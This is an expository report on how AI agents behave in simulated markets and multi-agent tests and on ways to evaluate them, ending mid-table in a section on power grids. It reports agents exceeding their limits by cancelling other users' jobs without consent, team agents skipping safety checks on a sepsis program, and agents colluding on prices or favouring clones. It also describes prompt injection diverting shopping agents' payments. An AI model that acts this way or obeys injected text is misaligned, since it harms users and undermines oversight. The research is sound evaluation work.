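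Copying others can make sense in this situation. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and high and low values are equally likely. Two traders have bought, which suggests both saw good signals, but the third trader's signal is bad. The bad signal cancels one of the good ones, and the other still implies a 70% chance that the value is high. If the price has not yet risen, the third trader should buy. The next trader faces the same choice, so a whole market can follow two early signals that were both wrong. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

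The AI agents followed their private signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the settings, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The agents ignored their own signals because of others' trades in at most 9% of decisions, versus about 20% for the professionals. When they did, they usually traded against the crowd. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes a similar contrast. In an experiment that tends to produce price bubbles when people take part, most of the language models traded at prices close to the asset's true value.

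Hansen and Lee call a decision rational if it follows the agent's private signal, although following other traders would sometimes have earned more. When they added guidance on maximising profit, the agents copied others more often when that was profitable, but still tended not to follow the crowd. Colour labels also affected their decisions. The agents behaved much as before when green marked the good signal and red the bad one, but made very few rational decisions when the colours were swapped, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant.

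The experiment covers only one cause of herding, because it gave each agent its own signal and tested whether the agent would copy others. In slides from June 2026, Lee (2026) distinguishes copying from other reasons AI traders might act alike, such as collusion or using the same model. The evidence on copying is also mixed, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites other work in which language-model traders amplified herding.

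### When every agent reads the same news

Ross and colleagues studied whether different models respond alike. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how each reacted to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then compared the behavior that this reaction did not explain, such as a tendency to buy after a price rise. More capable models were more similar in this unexplained behavior. Coming from the same vendor made no significant difference to how similar two models were.

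If such leftovers are independent, they cancel out as more models trade. If they are correlated, part of them never cancels. For *N* models whose leftovers have variance *σ*² (a measure of how widely they scatter) and average correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The second term does not shrink as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues estimated *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which gives these results:

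| Number of models | Variance if the leftovers were independent | Variance with the estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.010 |

These figures suggest that firms using ten vendors might behave only modestly less alike than firms using one, but they cover only seven models. Seven models give 21 pairwise correlations, but each model appears in six of the pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be.

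Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. Language models traded alongside random traders and saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. As the models' share of the market grew, the price stayed closer to the true value. In markets without random traders, the average gap between the price and the true value after the price settled ranged from about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models tested, but it traded more cautiously and so corrected errors more slowly.

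In a second version, every agent also received eight market comments each round. When the comments were mixed, every trade the three models made was still in the right direction. When all eight comments claimed the estimate was 25% to 30% too high, the benefit disappeared. In markets with only language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for the Gemini model.

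This shows that AI traders can fail together when they share bad information. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they obeyed instructions. Human traders might also have believed eight analysts who all agreed, but Ross and colleagues did not compare the agents with humans.

### Runs on a healthy fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank, used a fund instead of a market price to link their agents. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can redeem a share for £1 now or wait for a later payout (the currency is added here for illustration). To pay out £1 early, the fund has to sell £1.25 of its investments, so each redemption reduces what remains for the investors who stay. If *W* investors redeem and the investments return *r* for each £1, an investor who stays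 receives

*r* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

With *r* at £1.20, the best choice depends on everyone else:

| Other investors who redeem | Payout for staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1.20 | Stay |
| 10 | £1.13 | Stay |
| 20 | £1.00 | Either |
| 29 | £0.79 | Redeem |

Below a return of £1, every investor should redeem. Above about £1.53, every investor should stay, even if all the others leave. Between those figures, an investor has to guess what the others will do.

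Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI. The first was *Q-learning*, in which a program tries actions, records what each one earns and gradually settles on the one with the best record. When the return was guaranteed, the Q-learning investors coordinated well, all redeeming if it was below about £1.12 and all staying if it was higher. But when the fund could default and pay nothing, they redeemed even if the average payout was high enough to justify staying.

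The cause is the way the program learns. Suppose the fund pays £2 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise, so staying earns £1.60 on average if nobody redeems. In the main experiment, each default reduces the program's estimate of the value of staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row would reduce an estimate of £1.60 to about 94p, less than the certain £1 from redeeming. The chance of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but each training run lasted 500,000 rounds. Once a program has switched to redeeming, it rarely tries staying again, so its estimate stays too low. As more programs switch, staying becomes worse for the others.

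The second kind of AI was a language model, DeepSeek's R1. Each investor was a separate copy with identical instructions. The possibility of default made almost no difference, because the copies calculated the average payout. But when the best choice depended on what the other investors did, the copies disagreed. Some expected the others to stay, some expected a rush to redeem, and some assumed that either was equally likely.

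Anand and colleagues conclude that regulators need to know the types of AI that firms use. A supervisor who only counted the AI investors would miss the difference between these two groups.

Trading programs can also learn to collude without communicating, and so earn more than they would in a competitive market, according to Lopez-Lira's summary of work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. One way the programs did this was to avoid trading aggressively as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that language-model agents setting prices for competing sellers colluded, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

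Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that collusion of this kind benefits the programs, while the run on the fund leaves them all worse off. A stress test that checks only for falling prices could miss collusion, because the market might appear calm while other investors paid too much. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, named both collusion and greater volatility as risks from AI trading agents.

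### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the tasks:

| Experiment | What the agents decided | What they had in common | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Whether to trust a private signal or earlier trades | The record of earlier trades | Less copying than among professionals |
| Ross and colleagues, mixed comments | How much to buy or sell | An estimate of true value | Price closer to true value than with random traders |
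| Ross and colleagues, false comments | How much to buy or sell | Comments rejecting that estimate | Price further from true value |
| Anand and colleagues, Q-learning | Whether to leave a fund | The cost of other investors' redemptions | Unnecessary runs when the fund could default |
| Anand and colleagues, language model | Whether to leave a fund | The cost of other investors' redemptions | Split decisions when two outcomes were possible |

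Agents that share a model do not always act alike. Thirty copies of R1 disagreed in the fund experiment, while models from different vendors responded similarly in the trading scenarios. A likely reason is that the trading task gave the models a value to aim for, whereas the fund task had two defensible answers. If that is right, the number of vendors is a poor predictor of herding, and a tester should include tasks with an obvious answer and tasks without one.

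The agents' instructions explain some of the rest. Lopez-Lira found that agents followed their assigned strategies even when they lost money, and his presentation slides show that the mix of strategies affects whether bubbles appear. A modeller who fills a market with momentum traders has therefore partly chosen the result. In a simulation by Vidler and a co-author, making the agents slightly reluctant to trade stopped all trading.

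The rule that links the agents also affects whether following the crowd makes sense. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, an agent might sensibly resist the crowd, since doing so could cost it only some profit. In the fund, it might sensibly join the crowd, because staying while the others left could mean a loss even if the investments were sound.

### Right patterns, wrong reasons

Modellers often check a simulation by looking for patterns found in real markets. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes TwinMarket, a simulation in which, as in real markets, extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, turbulent days cluster, and prices go through booms and busts. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) uses scenarios such as an interest rate cut and an inflation shock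 to check that a simulated market is consistent with the real one.

Passing these checks is weak evidence that the traders are realistic. A standard statistical formula with no traders in it, in which a large price change today makes another more likely tomorrow, produces both extreme changes and clusters of turbulent days. Two simulations could also match the same price history but predict different effects if a regulator introduced a trading halt.

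Another difficulty is that language models may recognise the experiment. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy of R1 its own uncertain estimate of the fund's prospects, the copies stopped disagreeing about how others would behave. They all assumed that investors would redeem if their estimates fell below a certain level, which is the textbook solution. In some cases the model identified the problem in its written reasoning as a well-known type of game. Investors in a real crisis do not receive a list of payoffs, so copies of the model might disagree again.

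Anand and colleagues checked for this in the simpler version of the experiment, where the copies had no private estimates. They removed every reference to funds and investors, and the copies still failed to coordinate when two outcomes were possible. But with the new wording, fewer copies chose the action equivalent to redeeming, even though the mathematical problem was the same.

It is unclear whether a simulation of AI traders should match today's markets, because past prices come mostly from people and older algorithms. If language models behave differently from people, as several of these experiments suggest, a market full of them may not produce the usual patterns. Adjusting the agents until those patterns appear might then make the simulation less accurate.

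The right comparison would be with real markets in which AI agents trade with one another, but there is little such trading to study. In November 2026, *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* (The Business Times, 2026) described a bond trade by AI agents as the first of its kind. Three days later, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that human traders expected to keep their jobs for a while. Records of a few trades in calm conditions would not show how hundreds of agents behave in a crash.

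In a 2025 review of simulations of society built with language models, Larooij and Törnberg argue that such models may make the old problem of validating simulations worse. A critic can read the rule that makes a conventional agent sell but can't read a language model's reasons in the same way, and results from one model may not hold for another. Hansen and Lee tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are both much older than the models available to firms in late 2026. Their results may still hold for newer models, but someone has to repeat the experiment to find out.

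### What a comparison can still show

As with the selling spiral, a comparison can be valid even when the totals are unreliable. Ross and colleagues changed only the comments and kept the models, the price formula and the path of the true value the same, so the comments must have caused most of the difference in the agents' behaviour, apart from random variation between runs. The size of the effect on the price, which strayed five to seven times as far, is less likely to carry over to a real market because it depends on the value of *δ* and on how the random traders behaved.

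Anand and colleagues made a similar comparison by changing how much investors would recover in a default while keeping the average payout the same. When the recovery was larger, the Q-learning investors redeemed much less often. This supports their explanation that the programs overreact to extreme losses, and suggests how a developer could improve the training. The result is useful even if real funds don't have exactly 50 investors, as the simulated fund does.

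But some rankings in the same experiments reversed when conditions changed. Language models kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did, except when the comments were false. Q-learning looked like the more predictable design, but not when the fund could default. A comparison of AI traders therefore needs to cover several models, wordings and price rules as well as several shocks.

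A simulation's result applies only to the agents in it. Hansen and Lee, Ross and colleagues, and Anand and colleagues all used general-purpose models with instructions written for the experiment. A firm's own agent, with different data and trading limits, might respond differently. These experiments support claims that a failure is possible and that, under stated conditions, one design does better than another. They do not provide a failure rate for real markets, because the researchers chose the scenarios rather than sampling them from the events that agents will face.

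### From one bank's model to a fleet of agents

Central bank economists have also studied the problem theoretically. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph, extends the methods that banks use to manage the risk of faulty models. Lee also co-authored the herding experiment.

Nagaraj and Lee begin with a formula that banks use for loans. The expected loss is the probability of default, times the share of the debt lost in a default, times the amount owed. A 2% chance of losing 40% of a £1m loan gives an expected loss of £8,000. For an AI agent, they replace the three terms with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a harmful payment, typically loses half the money involved and can reach £10m, the expected harm is £5,000.

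A bank can hold capital against losses on loans because those losses are financial. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no equivalent reserve exists for some of the harm an agent can cause. For instance, if an agent publishes customers' private data, no amount of money can make the data private again.

Suppose ten firms each have an AI agent with a 1% chance of failing during a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 100 billion billion. If the only possible cause is a fault in a model they all share, the chance is 1%. The expected number of failures is 0.1 in both cases, so a supervisor who added up the firms' separate reports would see no difference.

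Agents that respond to one another create a further problem. In a simple model of this kind, each agent's action equals its own response to the news plus a fraction *d* of the average action. The average action is then

own response / (1 − *d*)

This has the same form as the earlier formula for a selling spiral. The agents' influence on one another doubles the response if *d* is 0.5 and multiplies it by five if *d* is 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more under stress, they can move together even when they do not share a model. Using more vendors would not remove that risk.

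All of these results are derivations. Nagaraj and Lee state that their numbers are illustrative and not calibrated to any real market or deployment. They check many of their formulas with simulations, but a simulation based on the same assumptions can only confirm the mathematics. They do not measure how often agents cause harm or how much agents defer to one another.

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest conclusion is that only prevention, not monitoring, can reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster. This follows from their assumption that no review can stop the harmful action in time. The assumption is reasonable for a payment that is final within a second, but not for one that a bank holds for an hour before sending. They would probably count a compulsory delay as prevention, since it changes what the agent can do. A regulator would therefore need to determine which actions are irreversible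 before applying the result.

They recommend limiting firms' shared dependence on any single model before problems occur. That would reduce the damage from a fault in one vendor's model. It is less certain that it would also reduce herding, because Ross and colleagues found that capable models from different vendors can respond alike.

Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers. To estimate *d*, a tester could give an agent the same news several times, changing only what it hears about other agents' trades. Suppose the agent sells 100 shares when it hears that the others sold an average of 100, and 150 when it hears that they sold an average of 200. It sells 50 more shares when the others sell 100 more, so *d* is 0.5. The tester could repeat the experiment in a simulated crisis to see whether *d* rises.

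## Agents meeting strangers: Melting Pot, Concordia and Magentic Marketplace

In most of the simulated markets described so far, one group of researchers wrote the instructions for every agent, but a firm's agent will deal with agents that other companies designed, including some its developers have never seen. Computer scientists who study games have worked on this problem for years, usually by withholding some agents from the developer until the test. They have repeatedly found that an agent that does very well with familiar partners can do badly with unfamiliar ones.

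### Codes that only copies understand

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to lay out coloured cards in order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on hints from the others. Two programs that train together can turn the hints into a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) describes a program that hints "blue" to make its partner play the first card from the left. A partner from the same training run plays that card, but a stranger would take the hint as information about blue cards.

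Researchers can look for such codes by pairing programs that trained separately, a check called *cross-play*. When *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) applied it to Hanabi, each program of one kind coordinated well with copies of itself but failed with every other program of that kind.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares two training methods that are both meant to make programs less dependent on private codes. These are their average scores in the three-player game, where Clone Bot is a program that imitates human players:

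| Partners | Other-Play | Off-Belief Learning (first level) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 23.98 | 20.52 |
| Programs from separate training runs of the same method | 17.36 | 20.41 |
| Clone Bot | 12.18 | 13.10 |

A developer who tested each program only with its own copies would choose Other-Play, although the other method did better with both kinds of unfamiliar partner. Both methods scored far lower with Clone Bot than with partners from another run of the same method, so success with one kind of unfamiliar partner did not mean success with the other.

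### The Melting Pot method

Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), extended this kind of test to 21 games. The developer receives a game and can train agents in it without limit. The tester trains a separate *background population*, often with particular habits. In a game about keeping a shared river clean, for example, one background agent cleans only if others are cleaning. The tester then puts the developer's agents, which can no longer learn, among these strangers and records the average reward per agent.

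Leibo and colleagues explain the design using the example of a self-driving car maker, which cannot know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. Their tests therefore vary the proportion of the developer's agents. In *visitor* mode, these agents are a minority and have to fit in with the others' habits. In *resident* mode, they are the majority and have to cope with a few outsiders. In a third mode, every player is a copy of one agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

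The *stag hunt*, a standard problem in game theory, shows why the mixture matters. Suppose two hunters who hunt a stag together earn 4 points each, a hunter who hunts a stag alone earns nothing, and a hunter who hunts a hare always earns 2.

| Company | Agent that always hunts stag | Agent that always hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 4 | 2 |
| Strangers, 70% of whom hunt stag | 2.8 | 2 |
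| Strangers, 30% of whom hunt stag | 1.2 | 2 |

The stag hunter earns twice as much among copies of itself, but that score doesn't show how many strangers will cooperate. Leibo and colleagues saw something similar in an eight-player version. They trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward and others to maximise their own. With two of the training methods, both groups did about equally well in training, but the group-minded agents scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only how to cooperate, so agents that did not cooperate could exploit them.

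In a game about running chemical reactions, by contrast, one group of agents did well together and among strangers but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some had specialised in one job and relied on others to do the rest. A supervisor should therefore test with copies as well as strangers, because a popular vendor's agent may meet both.

A supervisor also needs to know what happens to the other agents. A trading agent could do well by making everyone else worse off, and its own score would not show this. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring the background agents' average reward and how evenly rewards are spread among them. In one of their games, the arrival of group-minded agents greatly increased the background agents' rewards but left those rewards slightly less evenly spread.

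The method leaves a loophole because developers know the game in advance. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains this assumption as a way to isolate the effect of unfamiliar agents. In a later contest, 23 teams competed in 51 held-out scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular games, and that the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation. A firm that knew which market a regulator would simulate could prepare in the same way, even if it had never seen the other agents.

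### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the method to agents built on language models, and it held back the details of the situations as well as the partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest had 197 participants and that 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote the code around it, which controlled what the agent remembered and how it reasoned before acting.

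The agents spoke and acted in plain English, and a "game master" program decided the results. There were five kinds of situation. Merchants haggled over fruit, friends tried to agree on a pub, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played short games such as the stag hunt. In most scenarios, an agent could do well only by finding an outcome that also helped others.

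For two months, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score in public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final versions in 14 held-out scenarios, with new settings and new background agents. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five entries clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent.

Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have fitted their agents to the public scenarios. If so, the low final scores don't measure the best that language-model agents could do. Results also varied widely by task. The average score approached 90% of the maximum in one scenario, but each of five demands lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial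 behaviour. An agent that passes a test of easy deals could therefore still fail when it has to persuade a reluctant partner.

The ranking also changed when the entries played against different opponents. After the held-out scenarios, the organisers had the five leading entries and the baseline play one another. An entry called MegaMind, which picked from a set of "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, had led the first stage with a rating of 1588 on Elo, the system used in chess. In the tournament it came last of the six, below the baseline. The winner had been fourth in the first stage, with 1564. Its designer had told it to look for common ground while still considering its own profit.

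Some of this reshuffle was probably noise. A gap of 24 Elo points means the higher-rated player should win only about 53% of the time, and other ways of counting the tournament results put MegaMind fourth. But the same three entries took the top three places under every counting method, so the evidence for them is stronger than the evidence for the first-stage leader.

At least two teams tried to make their agents recognise copies of themselves. One agent used a clone detector to cooperate with identical agents, and another changed its strategy if it found others of its kind. They finished the first stage 20th and 23rd out of 26, so the tactic did not earn them a high rank. In a market, though, agents that recognise and favour their own kind would be close to colluding, and a tester who included only one copy of each agent would miss this.

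Gemma 2 was much weaker than the models available to firms in late 2026, so the scores are out of date. Stronger models might cope better with new partners, but a developer who receives a score every day could still fit the agent to the test, whichever model it uses.

### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the business that firms' agents will do. It simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The businesses are invented restaurants and contractors, each with its own agent. One version had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and another had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

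Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price to the customer, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. If the average price is $11, a suitable meal for $10 leaves the customer $22 − $10 = $12 better off. The same meal at a restaurant without live music leaves the customer $10 worse off.

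The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. An ordinary search gave worse results, and longer lists made them worse still. When the list grew from three businesses to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with very little reasoning, so it might do better with more.

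The agents also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of replying first as 10- to 30-fold, but in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and accepted 60% of first offers and 13.3% of third offers.

Suppose three equally good restaurants charge $8, $9 and $10. A customer whose agent compares them pays $8. If the agent takes the first offer, the customer pays $9 on average when replies arrive in random order, and $10 every time if the most expensive restaurant has the fastest agent. Restaurants would then gain more by speeding up their replies than by cutting their prices. A firm that tested its shopping agent with a single stand-in seller could never discover that the agent takes the first offer,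 because with only one offer, taking the first and choosing the cheapest give the same result.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and *prompt injection*, which is text disguised as an instruction to the agent that reads it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and a small Qwen model were vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. GPT-4.1 held up well even though GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, did not, so a test of one model is a poor guide to others from the same vendor.

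These results show that certain failures are possible and that some models avoid them better than others. They also suggest that held-out agents should include dishonest ones, because an agent can deal sensibly with honest sellers and still give all its money to a fraudulent one. But Bansal and colleagues report results for one model at a time, not for markets where different vendors' models interact. Their agents also did not learn from earlier purchases, so the experiments could not show whether customers' agents would learn to wait for a second offer.

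### Teams that stop checking

An agent can behave worse in a group even when its partners are not strangers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gave the same job to a single agent and to a team. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

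Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that treated only the right 27 would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for how much money.

In the team, a manager agent split the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models.

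Srinivasan and colleagues used another AI model to read the records. In the teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it harmed patients, and less likely to fix the harm after noticing it. They tended to keep to their own parts. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility* and have found it among bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to about 4 points.

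Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. This supports the explanation, because the safety lead's job was to do the checks the others had skipped.

The explanation worked less well on a second task, in which the agents built a program that recommended news articles. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the first task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A regulator who had measured the gap on one of these tasks would have predicted it poorly on the other, even for the same model.

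All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals, so a clash between vendors cannot explain the gap. The problem might be harder to solve between firms, because no firm's agent has the authority to change a competitor's system, and each firm could reasonably assume that the exchange or the payment network is monitoring the system as a whole.

### One agent for each user

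In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested a situation closer to that of competing firms by giving each agent a different user. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, several users needed the same limited resource. Either each user had a separate agent that could message the other agents, or one coordinator served everyone.

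| Shared resource and measure of success | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for a software release: share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

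In the fourth setting, the agents placed group food orders and booked trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed by setting. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large groups did nothing. As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, the user's request had almost always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent paid before receiving it.

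The vendors' models also differed in how they treated other users. When sharing the computing budget, the OpenAI and Alibaba agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score, so a regulator who looked only at the total would have preferred the agents that overrode other people's instructions.

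A remedy that the platform enforces is more realistic than a single coordinator. Competing firms cannot hand their customers to a coordinator that would need to see all their private information and could run the market as a monopoly. Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until the paying agent had read all its messages, then reran group orders that had failed. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% without it. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%. Like a cap on selling, the block applies to every agent, whoever made it.

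In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But someone had to give every agent the same instructions, and no firm can do that for its competitors' agents. Paliskara and colleagues also report each model separately, so their results do not show how a group would behave if half its agents came from one vendor and half from another.

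### Why the group needs its own test

Adding up the results of separate tests can hide the risk that comes from agents sharing a model or an input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In some groups, all nine received the same random number in their input, and in others each received a different one. Both kinds of group chose each service at nearly the same overall rate, but the groups with different numbers used the available capacity better.

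For example, suppose nine agents each choose service A a third of the time. If they choose independently, A receives about three requests in a typical round. If they all react to the same input in the same way, A receives nine requests in one round out of three and none in the others. The average is three in both cases, and a test of one agent would produce the same result for both groups.

A shared warning can have a similar effect. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road that would have saved them time. Of the 240 people in the experiment, 129 had an average journey of less than an hour, but none of the agents did. Two other families of models also tended to avoid the road, though less consistently. The first recommendation from this work is to test populations of agents, because a choice that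 is plausible for one agent can be harmful when all of them make it.

### What held-out agents can establish

A tester can treat held-out agents as a sample of the partners an agent might meet. Suppose a regulator picks 20 agents at random from all those in use, runs a firm's agent with each of them and sees no failure. If 14% of the agents in use would cause a failure, the chance of picking none of them would be 0.86 to the power 20, or about 5%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% would cause a failure. Testing with 60 agents and seeing no failure would lower that limit from 14% to about 5%. These limits apply only to one-to-one dealings, and the number of possible mixtures of agents is far larger.

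The calculation depends on drawing agents at random. A regulator cannot draw an agent that no vendor has built yet, and nobody knows whether next year's agents will resemble this year's. In the stag hunt above, the design that did better when 70% of strangers were cooperative did worse when only 30% were, although neither design had changed. A failure rate measured with this year's agents could likewise become wrong if the mix of agents changes.

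Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, asked whether a tester needs programs from several independent developers or can use repeated training runs of one program instead. They wrote versions of one training method with different code details, kept the 11 that produced competent players, and trained each eight times. In a cooperative game, partners from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89 on average, and partners from different versions scored 4.85. The difference was too small to matter, so repeated runs of one version were a fair substitute for independent programmers.

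That is good news for testers with small budgets, but all 11 versions followed the same method, and Wolski and colleagues tried only one game. Competing vendors do not agree on a method. In Hanabi, the two kinds of program scored about 30% and 36% lower with Clone Bot than with partners from separate runs of their own method, which suggests what can happen when methods differ. Twenty copies of one vendor's agent with slightly different settings would therefore be a much weaker sample than 20 agents from different vendors.

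Held-out agents make a better test than a firm's own stand-ins, even though neither can represent the future, because a firm can choose stand-ins that are easy to deal with and its developers can adjust the agent until it handles them well. Leibo and colleagues measured a version of this advantage. They trained special agents directly in the test scenarios, among the background agents that developers never see, and used the special agents' scores as a rough upper limit on what was achievable. In some games the ordinary agents scored far below that limit. A firm that practises with the same agents it is tested on can reach a score that it would not reach with different partners.

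A regulator can also renew the set. Leibo and colleagues planned to build new background agents as training methods improved. If a regulator adds vendors' new agents every six months, the set is never more than about six months behind the market. A firm may have no reason to replace a stand-in that its agent already handles well. A wide and recent set still cannot cover every future agent, but it covers more of the current ones, and the firm under test has not chosen which agents it includes.

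Renewing the set of hidden agents has drawbacks. The agents are expensive to run. Paliskara and colleagues report that a single pass through 74 of their scenarios with separate Opus 5 agents processed about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Each score also gives developers a clue about the hidden agents, so a regulator would need to limit attempts and retire agents after use. Teams in the Concordia contest made 878 submission attempts, many more than a regulator should allow. And when the set changes, a lower score may mean only that the new partners are more difficult. Contestants complained of a similar problem when the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through. A regulator could address this by keeping some old agents in each new set and also running last year's version of the firm's agent against it.

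New vendors also let the regulator check the set itself. Suppose earlier tests implied a failure with 5% of partners, and 20 new agents then come onto the market. The regulator should expect about one of them to cause a failure. If five do, the earlier set was almost certainly a poor sample of the new agents, because chance alone would produce five or more only about once in 400 tries. A few years of such checks would show how quickly these results go out of date. The regulator needs a working copy of each new agent for these checks, and the vendor may not want to hand one over.

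## Power grids: testing equipment through sealed vendor models

Grid operators have dealt with the same reluctance among companies that make equipment for solar, wind and battery plants. As a compromise, manufacturers usually supply sealed models of their control systems, and the operator runs the rivals' models together. These joint tests have helped engineers fix real problems. But when Texas suddenly lost hundreds of megawatts of solar power in 2021, investigators found that the models seemed to lack some of the features responsible for the loss.

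### How well-behaved inverters cause trouble

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which flows one way, but the grid uses alternating current, which swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second. An *inverter* uses fast electronic switches to convert direct current into alternating current. Most installed inverters follow the grid by measuring its voltage and adjusting their own current within milliseconds. In a conventional power station, the response of the heavy spinning generator to a disturbance depends largely on its physical build, while an inverter's response depends mostly on its software, which differs between manufacturers.

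Two inverters that each work well alone can disturb each other because each one's current changes the voltage the other measures. Suppose two solar farms share a long power line, and each has a controller designed to hold the voltage at a target. Each controller makes a correction 1.1 times as large as the error it measures (an invented figure).

| | One solar farm | Two solar farms |
|---|---|---|
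| Starting voltage | 1% too high | 1% too high |
| After one correction | 0.1% too low | 1.2% too low |
| After two | 0.01% too high | 1.44% too high |
| After three | 0.001% too low | 1.73% too low |

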